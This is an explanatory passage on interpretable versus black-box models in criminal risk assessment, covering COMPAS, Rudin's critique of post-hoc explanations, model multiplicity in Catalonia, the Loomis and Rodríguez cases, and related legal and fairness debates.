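Wang and her co-authors tested fairness only in Kentucky because the racial groups in the Broward sample were too small. They checked whether a given score meant the same risk for each group, and whether the AUC was similar across groups. For general reoffending over two years, the EBM and RiskSLIM roughly passed both tests for black and white people and for men and women. RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.705 for black people and 0.708 for white people. The Arnold tool's raw score failed the first test at its highest values, which few people reach. For violent reoffending, the EBM also failed that test, while RiskSLIM roughly passed. All the models did badly for people of other races, who made up about 2.5% of the sample.

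The first of these tests is close to the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Wang and colleagues chose not to use the test closest to ProPublica's, which would compare average scores across races, separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. They argued that using it requires a judgement about which inputs are themselves biased. That is a reasonable argument for leaving it out, but it means that their models passed the kind of test COMPAS had already roughly passed.

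Other researchers doubt that the Broward data can settle such questions. Bao and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that datasets from pretrial risk tools contain measurement errors and biases that make them poor benchmarks for fairness research. The problem affects accuracy too, because arrests partly reflect policing, so two models that predict arrests equally well may not predict crime equally well.

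### Why simple models can keep up

Zeng and her co-authors had already suggested an explanation in their study of prison records. When many different methods reach about the same accuracy, there must be a large collection of nearly equivalent models, and some of them may be simple. Rudin's group calls this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Formally, it contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

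$$L(h) \le L(h_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon$$

A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers still have to find that model, which is why Rudin's lab put so much work into search algorithms such as SLIM and CORELS.

Noise helps explain why the set of models nearly as good as the best might be large. Whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on things that questionnaires don't cover, such as a chance meeting or a passing patrol car. A complicated model can fit these accidents in its training data, but they won't recur in new data. Semenova, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, showed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that random errors in the outcomes make a model's performance on new data less dependable. Analysts who check their models on held-out data then tend to choose a simpler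 type of model, and a larger share of the possible models of that type is nearly as good as the best.

The argument's mathematical results concern labels flipped at random, but errors in arrest records may vary with race or neighbourhood. The mechanism also depends on analysts responding to noise by choosing simpler models. The argument applies most naturally to tables of meaningful facts, like criminal records. More data can reveal patterns that a small model misses, which is consistent with the Kentucky results, where the three-item score fell clearly behind.

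### When equally good models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person. That person's result then depends on which model the agency happened to choose.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied recidivism prediction in Catalonia, whose prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They used records of 17,542 releases to predict whether a person would return to prison for a new offence within five years. Using a version of SLIM, they found 78 scoring systems with nearly the same error on the training data and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They then applied all 78 to people released in 2019.

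Two models picked at random made the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in about 30% of people, for whom at least one model differed from the rest. For these people, two random models would differ roughly three times in ten. Most of them were close to the line between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies often found substantial disagreement on the COMPAS data, and suggest that their own requirements, such as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a score, may have reduced disagreement among their models.

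The models also gave very different weights to the same facts, even when their predictions matched. With a scoring system like Rudin's, a prisoner can see exactly how his score was calculated, but an equally accurate system might have given him the same score by weighting the facts differently. An accurate explanation of his score may therefore reveal little about why he, in particular, would reoffend.

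Black-box models have these problems too. In the same study, SLIM did about as well as CatBoost, a more complicated method that an outside audit had recommended for RisCanvi. Averaging the accuracy for reoffenders and the accuracy for non-reoffenders gives 70.0% for SLIM and 70.7% for CatBoost.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a typical single SLIM model, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% and raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, that means wrongly flagging about 200 fewer people and missing nearly 80 more reoffenders.

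## Why does Rudin want black boxes replaced rather than explained?

If readable models predict about as well as secret or complicated ones, a court loses little by insisting on a readable one. Rudin built her wider argument on that premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She criticised the growing field of post-hoc explanation because she thinks such explanations are too unreliable for decisions about someone's liberty or health. She thinks developers should build interpretable models from the start.

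In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, a practice Rudin objects to. Her team entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes on FICO's data.

### What goes wrong with explanations

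A perfect explanation of a model would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. For one person in ten, it explains a prediction the black box didn't make, and a defendant may have no way of knowing whether he is one of those people.

Even an explanation that matches all of a model's predictions can be wrong about how the model made them, because the two can reach the same predictions from different facts. Suppose a recidivism model uses only age and criminal record. Both differ by race in the data, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that uses race. A defendant would then be told that the model had flagged him for being black, which would be false. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with its regression. She would rather call such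 explanations "summaries of predictions".

An explanation can also hide a model's use of race. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could do this deliberately. They trained their own black box on the Broward data, then found short rule lists that matched most of its predictions but treated racial groups more equally. A dishonest company could show an auditor one of these lists as the explanation of its less fair model. The search used a modified version of CORELS, the algorithm Rudin had worked on, so even a very readable rule list can mislead when it stands in for another model. But the deception works only on people who rely on the explanation, because an auditor with the black box's predictions could compare the groups directly, as ProPublica did with COMPAS scores.

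Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. For the same photo, the map for "husky" can look almost identical to the map for "flute", because the maps show which areas were important but not how the network used them. Similarly, a defendant who sees a list of COMPAS's main factors learns that his age counts but not how much. And if a prediction looks wrong, staff who rely on an explanation have two models to check instead of one.

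Rudin's most practical complaint is that black-box scores are hard to combine with facts outside the data. For example, judges have to allow for the current offence separately because COMPAS leaves it out, and some may not know that it does. A judge using the three-item Broward score can see that it doesn't account for the drug treatment a man has just finished, but she can't tell which facts raised a COMPAS score of 7 or by how much.

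### What publishing COMPAS would fix

Rudin accepts that COMPAS is a black box only in the sense that it is secret, and that its documentation describes an interpretable model. If Northpointe published the formula, much of her case against explanations would no longer apply to COMPAS. Defendants could recalculate their own scores, and researchers would no longer have to guess how the score depends on age. But the questionnaire would be just as long, and some of its answers would still be a staff member's opinion. Agencies would also still be paying for a tool that a free rule list matches in accuracy in Broward County.

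Rudin adds that companies that keep their formulas secret have a reason to make them complex, because a rival could easily reconstruct a very short formula from its scores. She also points out that the seller of a score suffers little when it is wrong, while a prisoner may serve extra years.

Some people defend secrecy because they think defendants would game a published formula. Rudin answers that a well-designed score is hard to game without improving the thing it measures. This is partly right for recidivism. Defendants can't change their age or past convictions, and a court should welcome it if someone finds a job to lower his score. But defendants can lie about drug use or their friends, and they would have more reason to if they knew how each answer affected the score.

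### Errors on the form

In their 2020 article, Rudin and colleagues argue that transparency is itself a form of fairness. They mean procedural fairness, which concerns how officials reach a decision, whereas ProPublica compared error rates across groups. If a clerk's mistake raises one person's score, two people with the same history may be treated differently. Without the formula, the person with the higher score can't show that the mistake caused the difference.

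Longer forms give staff more chances to slip. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among *n* answers is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

| Answers | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 130, roughly the full questionnaire | 73% |
| 26, the most items behind either recidivism score | 23% |
| 3, the Broward points table | 3% |

Rudin used the same hypothetical 1% error rate to argue that more than half of COMPAS forms would contain an error. That is correct for the whole form, but most of those errors would be in answers that don't affect the recidivism scores. The 2020 article overstates the problem in suggesting that a 1% rate could put several errors on almost every form. With 130 answers, only about 37% of forms would have two or more.

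A weakness of short scores is that each answer matters more. One wrong entry in the three-item Broward score can roughly double a person's estimated risk. Rudin and colleagues mention a California case where someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. Errors are rarer and easier to find with a simple tool, but people still have to check for them.

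### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

Rudin's main example of a wrong COMPAS score is the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he had written to for help, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). At 16, Rodríguez took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had a job waiting outside prison and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. But in July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, which is a separate scale from the recidivism scores.

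Rodríguez traced the problem to question 19, which asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". His evaluator had ticked yes. Other prisoners let him see their forms, and he found one whose answers matched his except on that question. When staff reassessed another man and changed his answer to no, that man's score fell from 8 to 1. A rehabilitation coordinator then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody issued a new score, so he went back to the parole board in January 2017 with the old one. He eventually won parole and left prison that May, according to Wexler's article in The New York Times, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

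Rudin and colleagues write that Rodríguez could not show that the error had affected his score. Wexler says much the same in her newspaper article, but in her longer account she describes fairly strong evidence that it had. The error was a bad judgement by the evaluator, though Rudin cites the case as an example of a typing error. With a published formula, Rodríguez could have proved the effect by arithmetic instead of borrowing other men's forms. But the score stayed the same even though the coordinator had accepted that the answer was wrong, so he needed a right to have the score corrected as well as a right to see how it was calculated.

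### *State v. Loomis*

In the month the board turned Rodríguez down, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on whether judges may use COMPAS in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and he received a six-year prison sentence. He argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because he could not challenge a secret calculation and partly because COMPAS took his sex into account.

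The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis on 13 July 2016, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* by equivant, which owns COMPAS. The court also set limits, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender quotes in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning, including that the company keeps the weights secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017 (according to the law blog Written Description, 2017), so there is no national ruling on the question.

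The Wisconsin justices understood the calculation no better than Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion, quoted in the *UCLA Law Review* essay *Injustice Ex Machina*, that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, found it ironic in his commentary on the 2020 article that the court trusted judges to discount the score where appropriate, since a judge understands a secret score no better than the defence does.

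In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues added that a judge who can't combine the score with other facts must either ignore it and rely entirely on her own discretion, or follow it closely, so that a score meant only to advise her determines the decision. This is a little too stark, since a judge could learn from published studies how often people with a given score reoffend and use the score as a rough guide. But she still can't tell whether the score already includes a fact she is considering, so she may count it twice.

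### Two proposals, and the law since

Rudin proposed two possible rules. The stronger rule would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would let organisations introduce a black box only if they reported how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. She expects the ban to end the sale of secret recidivism scores. Governments or charities could instead pay a lump sum for a model and release it to the public. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

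The ban depends heavily on what counts as equal performance. It would rule out COMPAS in Broward, but in Kentucky, where boosted trees were slightly ahead on every task, a strict reading would allow the black box. The reporting rule avoids this problem but makes the seller test the models that compete with its own. Rudin complains elsewhere in the article that researchers often put too little effort into tuning the methods they compare with their own, and a company would have even more reason to neglect that tuning.

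Wexler prefers a narrower remedy, in which companies show their methods to the defence under a court order that forbids anyone to pass them on. Washington Monthly cites STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence. Its developer already offers defendants the source code on such terms and claims 54% of the US market. Such an order would have helped Loomis, but researchers and the public still could not have examined the COMPAS formula.

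Garrett and Rudin make the legal argument in *The Right to a Glass Box* (*Cornell Law Review*, 2024). They argue that courts have tolerated secrecy partly because they believe black boxes are more accurate. Without that advantage, the government has little to weigh against a defendant's constitutional rights. They conclude that interpretable models should be the norm in criminal cases and that the government should have to justify any exception.

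European law has taken a different course. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Other AI tools that police and similar authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk. Their makers will have to document them, test their accuracy, provide for human oversight and make them clear enough for users to interpret the results. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

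The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but it does not require the model to be interpretable. Rudin had criticised earlier European data protection rules for the same omission, because they did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

### Bias and simplicity

Alexandra Chouldechova, who had proved that COMPAS could not satisfy both sides' definitions of fairness, agreed that transparency matters. But in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020) she argued that a simple public formula is not enough, because a score only informs a decision. The rest of the decision, such as how to weigh a possible crime against time in jail, has no formula to publish. Rudin and colleagues accept this and suggest writing down more of how the decision is made. A court could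 estimate the expected harm and expense of each option for the public, the taxpayer and the defendant's family, then choose the option with the lowest total. They admit that even listing these harms and expenses would be a major challenge.

Chouldechova also pointed out that researchers can find bias from a model's outputs alone. They had done so with an algorithm that understated the health needs of black patients, and with commercial software that often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. She added that if the training data are unrepresentative, the problem may be as hard to see in a simple model as in a black box. Rudin and colleagues replied that bias is often much easier to see in a readable model. They doubted that ProPublica would have written about COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history.

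Chouldechova is right that the disparity could be detected without the formula. ProPublica needed only scores and arrests to compare error rates, and the gap would have been the same if the formula had been public. A public formula matters more for finding the cause. Researchers could have read from it how COMPAS treats age, which they were still trying to infer four years later.

Another objection is that simplicity can be unfair. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that, under their assumptions, when a rule simplifies a more detailed prediction by giving different people the same score, there is always a more complex rule that is more accurate and fairer to the disadvantaged group. A points table that treats four prior charges and twenty alike simplifies in this way.

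Rudin and colleagues answer that the proof is about approximating a complicated function, whereas an agency could look for a simple and fair model among the many that fit its data about equally well. This is a good reply when the data can't show which model is best, as seems common with arrest records, but it is weaker when there are enough records to show that the detailed model is better. What Kentucky's three-item score missed, for instance, could affect one group more than another.

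### People and scores

Shawn Bushway, a researcher at RAND, worried that when people use the score, decisions tied to criminal history leave no room for change, such as a person's progress in a re-entry programme. Route Fifty (2025) reports that a risk score in Louisiana can end a prisoner's eligibility for parole. It also reports that critics object because the score ignores what people have done to improve themselves in prison, an objection that publishing the formula would not answer.

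Rudin and colleagues say they do not want any decision to depend only on age and criminal history. They would use programme records where these are reliable and leave the rest to judges, perhaps within limits. For example, a judge might be allowed to lower the estimated risk because of mitigating facts but never to raise it. This limit is much easier to apply if the judge can see what the estimate already includes.

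Some critics want courts to stop using risk scores altogether. Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Colin Doyle argued in 2019 that pretrial scores rest on data too flawed for the scores to be fair. Rudin and her colleagues disagree because judges would then decide without statistics. They describe such judges as black boxes too, but more biased and inconsistent. They have a point about inconsistency, but judges, unlike COMPAS, have to give reasons that a higher court can review. Those reasons may still be post-hoc explanations in Rudin's sense, since they need not be what led to the decision.

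The other commentators mostly questioned the focus on COMPAS. Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University thought COMPAS got too much attention when less flawed tools were available. In the excerpt in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, Garrett noted that many common risk tools are not secret or especially complex, so findings about COMPAS in one county may not apply to them. Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania objected that COMPAS also measures needs, which takes more questions. Rudin and colleagues answered that asking people whether they would benefit from drug treatment might work as well as asking which of their relatives use drugs.

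All of this assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested that assumption in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see how it calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a clear model with two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

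The participants were members of the public estimating the prices of flats, and they had nobody to point out the errors. But a defendant has a strong reason to check his own score, and his lawyer can show the judge a mistake. Rudin's case for readable models is therefore stronger where the defence gets the calculation and has time to challenge it than where a busy official reads the score alone.
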